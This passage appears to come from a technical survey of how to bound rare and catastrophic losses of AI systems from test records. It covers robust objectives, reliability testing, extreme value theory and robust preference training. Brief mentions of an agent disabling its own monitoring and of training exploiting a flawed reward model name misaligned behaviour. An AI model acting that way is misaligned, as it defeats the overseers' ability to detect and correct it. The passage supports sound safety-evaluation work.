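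The drawback is that this method treats every loss as if it came from failures of maximum severity. Suppose that half of 1,000 episodes lose 0.05 and the other half lose 0.15. The average is 0.1, and the yes/no formula gives 0.1248, the same as for 100 complete failures. The data-first ball with the larger radius accounts for the small spread and gives 0.1111. Cappé and colleagues therefore recommend the full ball when the variance is much smaller than that of a yes/no loss with the same mean. A developer must either choose between the two methods before seeing the record or compute both predictions with log 2 added to a and use the lower one.

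The bandit experiments also show how a correction to the variance penalty can hurt performance. The UCB-V algorithm uses a variance penalty plus an extra term similar to Maurer and Pontil's. Cappé and colleagues compared it with other algorithms on five options whose rewards followed exponential distributions capped at 10. UCB-V was not competitive over 20,000 steps, even though its variance estimates should have given it an advantage. The extra term did not become negligible, because a good algorithm tries the inferior options only a few times. The algorithm based on the full data-first ball did best. These experiments measured lost reward instead of disappointment, but they involve the same difficulty of bounding an average from few observations.

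### The number of clean episodes needed

A developer needs about three million failure-free episodes to show at 95% confidence that a failure has a probability below one in a million. At 99.9999% confidence, the requirement rises to 13.8 million. Observed failures also raise it. Using the exact limit at 95% confidence, the developer needs 4.7 million episodes if one failure has occurred and 17 million if ten have.

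A system whose true failure probability is below the limit can easily fail such a test. If its failure probability is half the limit, it has a 78% chance of at least one failure in three million episodes. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is still 26%.

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft and other systems where software failures can kill. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They defend the number as reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they object that nobody can show by testing that an aircraft meets the requirement.

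They ask how long a program will continue to work after t₀ hours without failure. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After t₀ hours without failure, a system has a one-half chance of surviving another t₀ hours, so it must run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of lasting a billion more. This probability follows from a distribution for the failure rate that puts 95% of its probability below 3/t₀, so the Bayesian calculation gives the same 95% bound here as the rule of three. In general, Littlewood and Strigini expect classical and Bayesian answers to agree within an order of magnitude unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

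Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion without a prior. They calculate that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission would take, on average, about 1.1 million years of testing to produce one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. A precise estimate would take even longer because it requires more than one failure.

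Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolate from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini therefore see a long run without failures after a safety-critical fix as the only way to trust it. A developer who retrains a system after each failure therefore cannot simply count the clean episodes from before the retraining.

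Slow systems that can be tested quickly are an exception. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system that handles one input a month needs only 16 days of testing if each test input takes a tenth of a second. They regard this as irrelevant to flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Short conversations with a language model are closer to the exception, since thousands can run in parallel and three million are feasible.

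Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that the constraint is now often whether the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output was correct, can be trusted. If an oracle overlooks half of all failures, for example, three million episodes without a reported failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of only two in a million. The achievable limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and they reject a common reading of their earlier paper that no test can support a claim below one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses.

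### Prior evidence as a substitute for testing

Evidence from outside the test can reduce the number of episodes needed, but only if it is strong. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, note that developers can seldom justify a complete prior distribution, and that with few or no failures the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement, such as 80% confidence before the test that the failure probability is at most a target ε. It then uses the prior consistent with that statement that gives the least confidence after the test.

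This worst prior has just two points. For the claim that the failure probability is at most p, with p above ε and an initial confidence θ in the target, it puts probability θ on ε and the rest just above p. After T clean episodes the confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)^T / [ θ(1 − ε)^T + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^T ].

Suppose the claim is one in a million and the target is one in ten million. Reaching 95% then takes 0.8 million clean episodes if θ is 90%, 1.7 million if it is 80%, and 3.3 million if it is 50%. With even starting odds (θ = 50%), the method requires slightly more testing than the rule of three. However, only the Bayesian method's 95% is a probability that the claim is true.

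Zhao and colleagues also require a lower bound on the failure probability, to reflect the best that current technology can achieve. If this bound is one in a billion and θ is 80%, a single failure in the 1.7 million episodes cuts the confidence from 95% to about 2%. This is because the worst prior now puts the 80% on a failure probability of one in a billion, which makes a failure so unlikely that observing one is strong evidence against the claim.

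The developer must also justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation, verification of simple safety subsystems, and experience with similar products. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify much confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its earlier uses, an observer with no other knowledge should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, even if the new product is as similar to the old ones as they are to one another. This is enough for the calculation above only if "success" meant reaching a failure rate of one in ten million, which few earlier products will have demonstrated.

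Failure-free episodes from an earlier setting can raise confidence only to a limit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that moves to conditions with fewer adverse scenarios. With 200 failure-free trials in the new conditions, adding 1,000 from the old ones raises the conservative confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. This limit depends on the prior assumptions, so more old data cannot remove it.

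The record also has to distinguish the failures that matter from those that don't. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides whether to override a vehicle's planned action. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. They show that even when assessors try to use such a log cautiously, their conclusions can be dangerously optimistic.

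Doubts about independence also change the value of failure-free data. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to vehicles whose successive miles may not be independent, and finds that observed failures can let confidence in a limit rise towards certainty. This is probably because a long run without failures could come from either a safe system or outcomes that tend to repeat, whereas scattered failures are evidence against repetition.

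If no feasible test is long enough, a developer can deploy in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this for aircraft. Flight tests might provide only 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type may make 100 million or more. The tests only need to support operating a small fleet for the first six months. If no failures occur, those months then support operating a larger fleet for the next six.

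Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge, deploying in stages does not make the whole plan more likely to succeed. After 1,000 clean episodes, the chance that the next 100 are clean is 91%, but the chance of reaching a million clean episodes is one in a thousand. The number of stages doesn't change this, because the probabilities of the stages multiply to the same result. The argument for aircraft avoids this problem by starting with a substantial probability that the software has no faults, so the chance of success never falls below that probability, however long the deployment. Without that starting probability, staging helps only because the first failure is likely to occur while the deployment is still small, and the developer can then stop.

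## Losses with no known maximum

Every guarantee so far has relied on a known largest possible loss L. After 1,000 clean episodes at a = 3, the data-first predicted loss is 0.0030 × L, which grows without limit as L does. With no maximum, the data-first predicted loss is infinite for every radius r above zero and every record, including records that contain failures. For any record, we can build a distribution by multiplying the share of every observed outcome by e^(-r) and putting the remaining probability, 1 − e^(-r), on a single unobserved loss of size x. The divergence of this distribution from the data is exactly r, so it lies in the data-first ball, and its expected loss is at least (1 − e^(-r)) × x, where x can be any size.

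The candidate-first objective and the variance penalty stay finite, but only because they ignore outcomes missing from the record.

### No upper limit from data alone

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no choice of objective can avoid this. If losses have no upper limit and a 95% guarantee must hold for every distribution with a finite expected loss, any rule that meets the guarantee must predict an infinite loss on at least 95% of records, even for a harmless system.

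The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a short proof. For any system and any number y above its expected loss, there is a second system that behaves identically except that, with probability one in a million in each episode, it causes a loss large enough to raise its expected loss to y. A record of 1,000 episodes shows no difference between the two about 99.9% of the time. The rule must predict at least y on 95% of the second system's records, so it must also do so on at least 94.9% of the first system's. Making the extra loss rarer and larger raises that 94.9% towards 95%, and the argument works however large y is.

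When losses have no known maximum, two distributions can be almost identical and still have very different averages. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) states that, as a result, a confidence set that is always bounded has a confidence level of zero. Here, this means that for any rule that always predicts a finite loss, there are systems where it underestimates the average loss almost every time.

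If losses cannot be negative, a record can still put a lower limit on a system's expected loss, though not an upper one. By Markov's inequality, the average loss in the record exceeds 20 times the expected loss with probability at most 5%, so a twentieth of the recorded average is a lower limit at 95% confidence.

An upper limit needs a further assumption. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) notes that the classical one-sided bounds, including Maurer and Pontil's, all assume more than non-negative losses. A developer could assume a cap on the average squared loss. If this average is at most 1, then 1,000 clean episodes limit the expected loss to √(0.003 × 1), or 0.055, at 95% confidence. But no record can confirm the cap, because the squared loss has no known maximum either.

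The theorem is about averages, so the earlier 95% limit on the failure probability still holds however severe the failures might be. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, that limit is 0.003.

### Finite estimates of infinite risks

Many models of severe losses have a power-law tail, in which the probability of a loss above x falls roughly as x^(-γ). The exponent γ is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The expected loss is finite if γ is above 1, and the variance is finite if γ is above 2.

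If losses follow a power law, entropic risk is infinite for every α above zero, because exp(α × loss) grows faster than the tail of the distribution shrinks. It is also infinite for lognormal losses, even though their mean and variance are finite. For exponential losses with mean 1, entropic risk is finite only if α is below 1.

The estimate from data is still always finite, because it lies between the average and the largest loss in the record. Suppose the probability of a loss above x is x^(-3) for x ≥ 1, so the expected loss is 1.5. The median largest loss in 1,000 episodes is 11.3, and for a record with that maximum the estimated entropic risk at α = 1 is between 4.4 and 11.3. With a million episodes, the median largest loss is 113, and the estimate for a record with that maximum is between 99 and 113. The estimate keeps growing as the record gets longer, so no single record gives a meaningful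 figure.

The same problem affects the variance. With γ = 1.1 and a smallest loss of 1, the expected loss is 11 and the variance is infinite. More than half of the expected loss comes from losses above 745, but about half of all records of 1,000 episodes contain none that large. Across the records without such a loss, the variance-penalised predicted loss at a = 3 averages no more than about 7. The expected loss therefore exceeds the predicted loss far more often than the 5% allowed, even though the records contain plenty of losses.

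### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of losses larger than any on record by extrapolating from the largest recorded ones. A common method sets a high threshold u and looks only at the exceedances, the amounts by which losses above u exceed it. Under fairly mild conditions, their distribution approaches a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises. For a heavy tail this is

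probability(loss > u + y, given that loss > u) ≈ (1 + y/(γσ))^(-γ),

where γ is the tail index and σ sets the scale. The exceedances provide estimates of both numbers, and the formula then covers losses of any size.

Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, fit this formula to Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990. The data contain 2,167 claims above one million kroner. They use the largest 5%, about 108 claims above a threshold of 9.97 million, and estimate γ = 2.03 and σ = 7.03. By the formula, a claim exceeds 100 million with a probability of about 0.0009. The variance is infinite if the index γ is 2 or less, and the 95% interval implied by their calculations runs from about 1.3 to 4.4, so even 2,167 claims are not enough to determine whether the variance is finite.

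That interval assumes the formula is right. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, quote the statistician Stuart Coles, who warned that this kind of extrapolation rests on "unverifiable assumptions" and that the usual error margins are only lower bounds on the uncertainty. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) proves that an interval for the tail index valid over a broad family of distributions must allow for the worst bias that departures from an exact power law could cause. The analyst therefore has to bound those departures in advance.

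### Worst-case tails around a fitted model

One way to allow for errors in the fit is to take the worst case over a ball centred on the fitted model. Unlike the empirical distribution, a fitted tail gives some probability to losses of every size, so a candidate-first ball around it can include models that give enormous losses more probability than the fitted model does.

If the model gives losses above x a tiny probability p, raising this to q adds about q × log(q/p) to KL(Q, model), so a ball of radius r allows q to be roughly r/log(1/p). Because of the logarithm, even a small ball can include distributions that make extreme losses far more likely than the model does. Under an exponential model with mean 1, a loss above 100 has a probability of about 4 × 10^(-44). A ball of radius 0.003 around that model contains a distribution that raises this probability to about one in 30,000.

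Blanchet and Murthy show that, for an exponential-type model, the worst-case tail probability falls only about as fast as 1/x. In the exponential example, the ball contains distributions with infinite variance, but the worst-case expected loss is finite, at about 1.08. If the model is a power law or lognormal, the worst-case expected loss is infinite at any radius. This follows from the candidate-first formula with the model in place of the data, which contains the same exponential average that makes entropic risk infinite.

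Other measures of distance give different worst-case tails. Blanchet and Murthy analysed the Rényi family of divergences, which includes KL as a limiting case. Birghila and colleagues covered a wider range of divergences and also studied the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form (order 1), this is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives the worst case for a power-law model with index γ above 1. The last row follows from the general argument of Birghila and colleagues.

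| Ball of radius r around the model | Worst-case probability of a loss above x, for large x |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Power law with index γ/2 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | About r/x, whatever γ is |
| KL(Q, model) | About r/(γ log x) |
| KL(model, Q) | 1 − e^(-r), however large x is |

For the chi-squared ball, a smaller radius lowers the worst-case probabilities but does not change the index.

Both papers propose choosing the divergence to suit the uncertainty in the tail index. For the Danish claims, Birghila and colleagues chose a divergence that lowers the index from 2.03 to about 1.3, the heavy end of the 95% interval. The resulting worst-case tail was only slightly heavier than the fitted model's confidence limits, which they took as a sign of a good fit. However, they estimated the ball's radius from the distance between the model and the same claims, so the radius could not reflect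 any kind of loss missing from those claims.

### Worst-case CVaR at extreme levels

Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, examines how these heavier tails affect CVaR. Deo keeps the radius of the ball fixed and shrinks the fraction s of worst episodes.

For a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius δ, the worst distribution shifts the worst fraction s of losses up by δ/s. This raises CVaR by δ/s, and the Wasserstein distance is exactly δ because a fraction s moves a distance δ/s. The table applies this result at δ = 0.1 to two of Deo's example distributions. The probability of a loss above x is (1 + x/3)^(-3) in the first, a power law with index 3, and exp(−x^1.5) in the second, which has a light tail.

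| Worst fraction s | Power law: true CVaR | Power law: worst case | Light tail: true CVaR | Light tail: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.9 | 27.9 | 3.1 | 13.1 |
| 0.1% | 42 | 142 | 4.0 | 104 |
| One in a million | 447 | 100,447 | 6.0 | 100,006 |

At the most extreme level, the worst case barely depends on the distribution at the centre of the ball. The relative error is largest for the light tail, where the true CVaR grows only as a power of log(1/s).

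A chi-squared ball is less extreme because the divergence added by making a loss more likely depends on how rare the loss was under the model. Multiplying a small probability p by a factor b adds about pb²/2, so a ball of radius δ can raise p to about √(2δp). For a power law, the worst-case CVaR then grows roughly as the square of the true CVaR. With tail index 3, reducing the tail probability s by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the true CVaR by about 10 and the worst case by about 100. For the light tails that Deo considers, the two grow at the same rate, and the worst case is too high by a constant factor, which is 2 for exponential tails and 1.41 for normal ones.

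The chi-squared worst case is finite only if the tail index is above 2, which the Danish estimate barely satisfies. The worst-case CVaR over a KL ball is infinite for every power law.

Shrinking the radius along with s could control the inflation, but Deo points out that the right rate depends on the tail, which is unknown.

### Deo's remedy

Deo changes both the centre of the ball and the divergence. The new centre keeps the data up to an intermediate level, a loss v that a fraction s₀ of recorded episodes exceed. The fraction s₀ is much larger than s, so enough losses lie above v to estimate the tail. Beyond v, a power law takes over:

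probability(loss > x) = s₀ × (x/v)^(-γ).

The Hill estimator of γ is the reciprocal of the average of log(loss/v) over the losses above v. Suppose that 50 of 500 episodes have losses above v = 2 and that the estimate of γ is 3. The loss exceeded with a probability of one in 1,000 is then 2 × 100^(1/3), or about 9.3. Light tails have a similar formula, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a power law, but it needs a different estimator.

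The new divergence is the average, under the centre, of e^(t−1) − t, where t is the ratio of the new probability to the old. It grows exponentially with the ratio, so bounding it tightly limits how much more likely a rare loss can become. With radius 0.1, a KL(Q, model) ball can make a one-in-a-million loss about 12,000 times as likely, and a chi-squared ball about 450 times. Deo's ball can make it only 12.5 times as likely, and it excludes distributions with a smaller tail index than the centre's.

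Deo proves that the resulting worst-case CVaR grows at the right rate as the record grows, even when s is so small that the record is unlikely to contain any loss from the worst fraction s. For light tails, the ratio of the worst-case CVaR to the true CVaR approaches one. For power laws, only the ratio of the logarithms of these two quantities approaches one. This is a weaker result, since a prediction that was always half the true CVaR would satisfy it. Neither result limits the probability of disappointment to e^(-a), so Deo tests coverage by experiment.

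### Tests on simulated and real losses

When the centre has the true tail, at s = 1% and radius 0.1, Deo's worst case is 1.1 times the true CVaR for the power law in the table above and 1.2 times for the light tail. A chi-squared ball with the same centre gives 1.9 and 1.4 times the true CVaR. Centred on a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance, a chi-squared ball gives only 0.3 and 0.7 times, so its larger margin does not make up for a centre with the wrong tail.

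In simulations with 500 losses per sample and 100 repetitions, Deo's estimate was at least as high as the true CVaR in more than 95% of samples at every level tested, for both a heavy and a light tail. The lowest estimate was 25% too low, while estimates based on a normal distribution could be more than 60% too low. When Deo replaced a random 10% of the heavy-tailed losses with lognormal ones, that share fell to between 87% and 93% of samples. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 around the data gave a high enough estimate in only 60% to 70% of samples. A fixed-radius ball can therefore give estimates that are far too high at very extreme levels but too low at moderate ones.

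For the Danish claims, Deo took 30 partly overlapping windows of 200 claims and compared each estimate of CVaR for the worst 3% with its value in the full data set. In 26 windows the estimate was at least as high as this benchmark and lower than the chi-squared estimate. In the other four it was too low, though by much less than an estimate based on a normal distribution. The equity test estimated an insurer's losses from daily returns on 48 industry portfolios between 2004 and 2024, using 30 windows of 150 days. The estimate was at least as high as the benchmark in 27 windows, and in those its excess over the benchmark was 30% to 50% smaller than the chi-squared estimate's.

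These shortfalls occurred in 13% and 10% of windows, more often than a 95% guarantee allows, although 30 windows are too few to measure the rate precisely. The Danish test also involves little extrapolation, since the worst 3% of 200 claims is six claims, and each window therefore already contains losses from the part of the tail that the method estimates.

Extrapolating further into the tail magnifies any error in the tail index. The Hill estimator has a standard error of about the index divided by the square root of the number of exceedances, which is 0.42 for an index of 3 and 50 exceedances. If the index is exactly 3, the loss threshold exceeded with probability one in a million is 46 times the threshold exceeded with probability 10%. This factor falls to 29 if the index is one standard error higher and rises to 87 if it is one standard error lower.

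### Catastrophes of a different kind

Deo's method assumes that the tail continues in the same form beyond the data, instead of assuming a known maximum loss. This assumption is most plausible when the same process produces small and large losses. A large fire usually begins like a small one and spreads further, and a similar argument might hold for an AI agent that sometimes makes payments of the wrong amount. The assumption is much less plausible if a catastrophe requires something that the small failures do not involve, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring.

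Blanchet and Murthy give an example with a gap between mild and severe losses. They draw 2,000 losses from a power law with index 1.1 and add 50 to every loss above 5, so that none falls between 5 and 55. They then estimate the loss that only one episode in 1,000 exceeds, whose true value is about 584. For most settings of the standard method, the whole 95% confidence interval lies far below this value, even though about 17% of the losses, which is hundreds of them, lie above the gap. Their worst-case bound around the fitted model does cover the true value, but they had to choose how heavy a tail to allow, using their knowledge that the expected loss was finite.

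A catastrophe missing from the record is harder still to account for. Suppose that ordinary losses follow a power law with index 3 and a smallest loss of 1, but one episode in a million causes a loss of a billion. The catastrophe adds 1,000 to an expected loss that would otherwise be 1.5, yet a record of 1,000 episodes has a 99.9% chance of omitting it. Even a perfect fit to the ordinary losses gives a CVaR of 150 for the worst one in a million episodes, when the true value is about a billion. The fitted tail gives a loss above a billion a probability of 10^(-27), which Deo's ball with radius 0.1 can raise to only about 6 × 10^(-26). A KL(Q, model) ball of the same radius allows for the catastrophe, but its worst-case expected loss is infinite.

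Extreme value theory cannot extrapolate from a record without failures, because every loss is zero and none exceeds a threshold. Forecasts for language models avoid this by extrapolating a graded score instead of the loss. This requires a score that rises steadily towards the failure of concern. If no such score exists, the developer can still put an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe by counting episodes without failures, but any finite bound on the expected loss depends on a judgement about severity from outside the record.

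## Training and choosing AI systems under the two objectives

A developer can minimise either objective while training a system, or use it afterwards to choose among finished systems. In training, the objective determines how strongly each recorded episode influences the next update to the system. Failures missing from the record have no influence on these updates, even under the data-first objective, whose predicted loss allows for them.

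### How the objectives weight episodes

Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the system's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. Each episode has its own gradient, which describes how its loss changes with the parameters. If the objective is the average loss, the overall gradient is the average of these gradients, so each episode has weight 1/T. If the objective is the worst-case expected loss over a ball of distributions, each episode's weight is its probability under the worst distribution. That distribution changes with the parameters, but this does not affect the gradient, because a small permitted move away from the worst distribution has no first-order effect on the expected loss.

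The weights follow from the formulas for the predicted losses, by working out how much each one rises when a single episode's loss rises slightly. As multiples of 1/T, they are

candidate-first: exp(α × loss) / average of exp(α × loss)

variance penalty: 1 + √(2a/T) × (loss − average loss) / standard deviation

data-first: e^(-r) × G / (u − loss),

where G is the geometric mean of u − loss over the record. The data-first predicted loss, for example, is u − e^(-r) × G. A small rise in one loss lowers the average logarithm of u − loss by that rise divided by T × (u − loss), and G falls by the same proportion.

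Suppose a record of 1,000 episodes contains one failure with a loss of 1, ten near misses with a loss of 0.1 and 989 harmless episodes. The weights at a = 3, as multiples of 1/T, are as follows.

| Objective | Harmless episode | Near miss | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance-penalised | 0.995 | 1.23 | 3.3 |
| Candidate-first | 0.995 | 1.15 | 4.2 |
| Data-first | 0.994 | 1.08 | 5.7 |

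The variance penalty spreads the extra weight most evenly, because its weights are linear in the loss. The data-first objective concentrates the extra weight on the failure, because 1/(u − loss) rises steeply as the loss approaches u (1.21 here).

Any probability that the data-first objective puts on an unseen loss of L raises the predicted loss but adds nothing to the gradient, because L does not depend on the parameters. If all 1,000 recorded losses are equal and below L, each episode has a weight of 0.997. Training then takes steps in the same direction as it would for the average loss, but 0.3% shorter.

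In theory, the data-first objective could do better. Bennouna and Van Parys assume that every decision's loss is known in every scenario, even those that have not occurred. The objective would then put the extra probability on whichever scenario is worst for the current parameters, and the gradient would push training to improve the system there. In practice, a developer has to supply the scenario, for example by writing a dangerous request and scoring the system's response.

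### Networks that fit their training data

A large network can often bring the loss on every training example close to zero. If every loss is zero, any reweighted average of them is also zero, so the same parameters minimise the average loss, the variance penalty and the candidate-first objective. The data-first objective only adds the constant (1 − e^(-r)) × L, so they minimise it too.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, demonstrated the problem using a simpler worst case. They divided the training data into known groups and minimised the average loss of the worst group. In their Waterbirds data, most waterbirds appear against water, and the smallest group is waterbirds on land. The task in CelebA is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and the task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows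 from or contradicts another. The table shows percentage test accuracy on the worst group after training on the average loss and after training on the worst group's loss.

| Data (smallest group / all training examples) | Average loss, standard training | Worst group, standard training | Average loss, stopped early | Worst group, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (56 / 4,795) | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
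| CelebA (1,387 / 162,770) | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI (1,521 / 206,175) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, minimising the average loss and minimising the worst group's loss both fitted the training data almost perfectly, and the choice between them made little difference except on Waterbirds. When training stopped early, the networks could no longer fit every example, and those trained on the average loss fitted the rare groups poorly. Training on the worst group's loss prevented this and lowered average test accuracy by only one to three points. A much stronger penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image tasks but did not help on MultiNLI.

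Sagawa and colleagues point out that earlier work on worst-case training, including that of Duchi and Namkoong, had focused on models that cannot reach zero training loss. In Duchi and Namkoong's classification experiments, training with the chi-squared ball improved performance on rare classes and slightly worsened it on common ones.

Later work examined whether other weights or loss functions would avoid the problem. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) observes that the reported failures of reweighting in neural networks all involved losses with exponential tails, such as cross-entropy. But Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a similar result for squared loss. Their result covers weights that change during training, so it applies to the candidate-first ball, the chi-squared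 ball and CVaR.

The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training examples. With squared loss, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so training can move the parameters only within the space spanned by the training inputs, however the examples are weighted. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the examples, and training ends there under any weighting that brings the training loss to zero. Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed reweighting and worst-group training all converged to the same values for the model's 784 parameters.

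They extend the result to very wide neural networks, provided that the learning rate is small and the weights settle at positive values. Regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data substantially. (In a neighbouring setting, *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) finds that exact fitting also harms robustness to perturbed inputs.)

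These results describe training that continues until the loss vanishes. Sagawa and colleagues note that developers usually fine-tune language models for a small, fixed number of passes through the data, so the weights can still matter in that case. However, the smallest group in their experiments had 56 training examples, and stopping early helps a network use rare examples only if the training data contains some.

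The developer needs new episodes, collected after training, to make a claim about the finished system. A low objective value at the end of training is not a valid predicted loss, because training fitted the parameters to that particular record. A data-first ball large enough to cover every choice of parameters does not help if each natural-language prompt counts as a separate outcome, because the radius it needs grows with the number of outcomes.

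### Systems that generate their own episodes

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the rewards it receives for its actions. Each update changes its behaviour and therefore the distribution of its episodes. An update could raise the probability of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the episodes recorded before it would not show the change. A ball of distributions around the one recorded in those earlier episodes therefore gives no guarantee about the updated system.

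When a chatbot answers single questions, the distribution of users' prompts is fixed, because it does not depend on the chatbot's answers. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) accordingly takes a worst case over distributions of prompts. For an agent that uses tools, only the distribution of initial tasks is fixed in this way, since what the agent observes later depends on what it did earlier.

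The gradient also takes a different form, because the parameters change how often each response occurs and not how bad it is. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, derive it for an entropic objective. They sample several responses to a prompt and raise or lower the probability of each response in proportion to its advantage,

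(1/β) × [ exp(β × reward) / average of exp(β × reward) − 1 ].

A negative β makes the entropic objective risk-averse. As β approaches zero, the advantage becomes the reward minus the average reward, as in the ordinary objective. Suppose 15 of 16 responses succeed with a reward of 1 and one fails with a reward of 0. The failed response has an advantage of −0.94 under the ordinary objective and −2.9 under the entropic objective at β = −4, so the entropic objective discourages it about three times as strongly.

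If all 16 responses succeed, every advantage is zero, whatever the value of β. For a failure that occurs in one response in 10,000, this happens 99.8% of the time. Jiang and colleagues use a positive β, which favours risk, to help models find unusual solutions to mathematics problems. They remove prompts whose sampled responses are all right or all wrong, which suits that purpose but also discards the groups with no failures. Across five models and six benchmarks, using a positive β raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct, without lowering the accuracy of single attempts. They did not test risk-averse values of β.

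Risk-averse training is more developed in control tasks. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) applies the entropic objective to the return, the total discounted reward of a run. For small β, the objective is approximately the average return plus β/2 times the return's variance, as for a fixed distribution. But here both terms depend on the agent's behaviour, so an agent can lower the variance by avoiding dangerous situations.

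Jonnalagadda and colleagues apply the entropic formula at every step instead of once to the whole return, which makes the calculation tractable but changes the objective slightly. They also replace the exponential average over next states with a lower bound that uses a learned model of those states. As this model approaches the true probabilities, the bound approaches the ordinary average and no longer includes the entropic adjustment for risk. They show that their value estimate then becomes an ordinary one, with an adjustment for how unpredictable the next state is. Good results on control tasks are therefore weak evidence that the method responds to rare failures as the exact entropic objective would.

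### The KL penalty to a reference model

Most reinforcement learning from human feedback already includes a KL divergence, but for a different purpose. The developer starts from a reference model and maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new model, reference model),

where β is now the price of moving away from the reference. The penalty preserves the reference model's fluency and general behaviour, and limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward.

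In a KL ball over episodes, the divergence limits an imagined adversary who chooses the distribution to maximise the loss, whereas in the penalty above it limits the developer, who chooses the model to maximise the reward. The solutions have the same form. The worst distribution in the candidate-first ball multiplies probabilities by exp(α × loss), and the best model under the penalty multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β). By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the best model's penalised reward is a risk-seeking entropic average of the reward.

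The KL penalty alone does not usefully limit rare failures. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response with probability one in a million, and a flawed reward model scores that response 1 point above every other. At β = 0.1, the optimal model under the penalty multiplies the response's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so it gives the harmful response about 2.2% of the time.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses both divergences in one method. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses labelled to show which is better. The KL penalty to the reference model is built into the DPO loss. The method then takes the worst case of that loss over a candidate-first ball around the labelled pairs.

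### Robust training on human preferences

Xu and colleagues approximate the worst case by weighting each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where the temperature τ corresponds to 1/α. They choose τ directly, so the weighting does not weaken as the dataset grows. It is therefore meant to account for a change in preferences rather than sampling error. At τ = 0.005, the lowest value they report, a pair whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight.

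They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on pairs labelled by a reward model, and tested them on standard benchmarks. With the 8-billion model at τ = 0.01, the score for following instructions rose from 0.62 under ordinary DPO to 0.75 and the mathematics score rose from 0.03 to 0.22, but the score for multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36. With the 1-billion model, ordinary DPO scored 0.48 for following instructions after two, four or six passes through the data, while the robust version reached 0.56, so early stopping does not explain the gain for that model.

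In a smaller experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that favoured text expressing fear, then moved the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training ones and got worse as they moved away, while the robust version stayed stable. Both experiments measure average performance under changed conditions. Their theory guarantees that the error in the robust version's parameters shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of pairs, compared with the square root for ordinary DPO.

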